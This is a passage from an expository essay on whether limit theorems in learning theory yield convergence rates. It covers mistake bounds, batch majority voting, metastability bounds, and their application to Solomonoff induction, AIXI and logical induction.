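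In one example, the possible rules are "a whole number is positive if it is at least k", one for each k. The learner can answer "negative" until it meets its first positive number, n. At most n rules then remain, and by always predicting with the majority of them it makes at most log₂ n further mistakes. The opponent can choose n as large as it likes, so no single bound on the number of mistakes holds for every game. The learner is guaranteed only that its mistakes will be finite in number, which is a pure limit guarantee.

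When the examples are independent, the proof turns this guarantee into an exponential rate. Suppose the strategy has at least a 3/4 chance of reaching a perfect rule after 1,000 random examples. Given 100,000 examples, we can split them into 100 batches, run the strategy on each and take the majority vote of the 100 resulting rules. The vote can be wrong only if half or more of the rules are imperfect, and the chance of that is below 4 in a million. With 200,000 examples, it is below 2 in 100 billion.

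This is the best support for the claim that limit results lead to rates, because the proof uses the limit guarantee itself. However, the figure of 1,000 examples depends on the unknown distribution, so the full method has to estimate a suitable batch size from the data.

If k can be any real number, the opponent can forever name the midpoint of the interval where k might lie and declare the prediction wrong. The best rate is then 1/n, which is roughly the size of the gap between the nearest examples on either side of k.

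The rate can be arbitrarily slow when the opponent can play a harder game forever. In this game, the opponent names one point, then two, then three and so on, and every combination of labels for each new set must be possible whatever the earlier labels were. The opponent can do this forever with the class of all labellings of the whole numbers, which is why the coin-flip labels were so hard to learn.

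### What separates the cases

The most common way to get a rate is to narrow the class of possibilities. Appel and Kosoy's bound covers a finite list of models, and the agents discussed earlier had finite-time bounds only in small Markov decision processes or finite classes. Miyabe's theorem, by contrast, rules out a computable rate for sufficiently general computable predictors.

Calibration shows that a guarantee can also cover every possible sequence if it requires less of the predictor. The voting argument depends on a third condition, that the examples are independent, which lets a learner start again on fresh data and compare the results. But Solomonoff's predictor and a logical inductor each receive a single history and may need all of it to recognize a pattern.

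Defenders are therefore right that researchers often find finite bounds for problems related to the one a limit theorem covers. But those problems are usually smaller or easier, so critics can fairly object when someone uses the bounds to support the original guarantee. The order of discovery also favours defenders less than their argument suggests, since in calibration the finite bounds were already enough to prove the limit theorem.

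### Bounds on when a stable stretch must come

A limit theorem can have finite consequences even when no computable rate exists. Convergence to some limit is equivalent to the following property, which Terence Tao popularized in 2007 under the name metastability:

For every ε > 0 and every function F, there is a step N such that all terms from step N to step N + F(N) lie within ε of one another.

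The function F sets how long the stable stretch must be, and it may require longer stretches at later starting points. If a sequence did not converge, then for some ε every step N would have two later terms more than ε apart. We could choose F(N) large enough that the stretch starting at N includes both terms, and then no stretch would be stable to within ε. So a sequence that has the property for every F must converge.

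For a sequence that never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, it is easy to calculate how long one might have to wait for such a stretch:

1. Start at step 1 and mark off consecutive stretches, each beginning where the last one ended. A stretch that begins at step n ends at step n + F(n).
2. If the sequence rises by more than ε during a stretch, that uses up more than ε of the available range.
3. The whole range is 1, so this cannot happen in all of the first 1/ε stretches (rounded up). At least one of them is stable.

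With ε = 0.1 and stretches of a million steps, one of the first ten must be stable, so a stable stretch begins by step 9,000,001. If each stretch is instead as long as the number of its first step, the first ten run from step 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, and so on up to 512 to 1,024. The bound is the same for every sequence of this kind, including the Specker sequence, for which no program can calculate a rate of convergence.

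However, the value can still change after the stable stretch. In the earlier example of a Specker sequence, the value stayed at 0.5 from step 3 to step 999 and then jumped to 0.625. Requiring long stretches also makes the bound enormous. If a stretch that begins at step n must last 2^n steps, the first four begin at steps 1, 3, 11 and 2,059, and the fifth begins at a step with about 620 digits.

Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner proved an explicit bound of this sort for long-run averages of repeated measurements, which in general have no computable rate of convergence. Their bound depends on the tolerance, the required stretches and the size of the measured quantity, but not on the system that produces the measurements.

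Nobody appears to have applied metastability by name to Solomonoff induction, AIXI or logical induction. For Solomonoff's predictor, a similar result follows from the bound on its errors. On a sequence with a 100-bit program, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. If we divide the sequence into blocks of a million bits, at least one of the first 101 blocks therefore contains no such step, and the same holds for blocks of any other lengths. This is better than metastability alone, which guarantees that a value is steady but not that it is right. For example, the late starter's error stays at 1 for 10^100 steps.

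AIXI's shortfall in reward need not converge, so there is no limit theorem to turn into a rate. For logical induction, the published algorithm's cap on winnings limits how often a price can swing. Suppose a trader puts all its money into a sentence whenever the price is 40 cents or less, and sells when it reaches 60 cents. Each round trip multiplies its money by 1.5, and the trader collects without waiting for a proof. With a budget of $1 and a starting weight of 2^−20, it can complete at most 36 round trips after it joins the market. So among any 74 successive stretches of days from then on, at least one contains no swing between those two prices.

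The published algorithm gives a typical 20-bit trader a smaller weight, about 2^−1,000,000, which allows about 1.7 million round trips. The definition of a logical inductor permits any prices at the beginning, so it sets no upper limit on the number of round trips.
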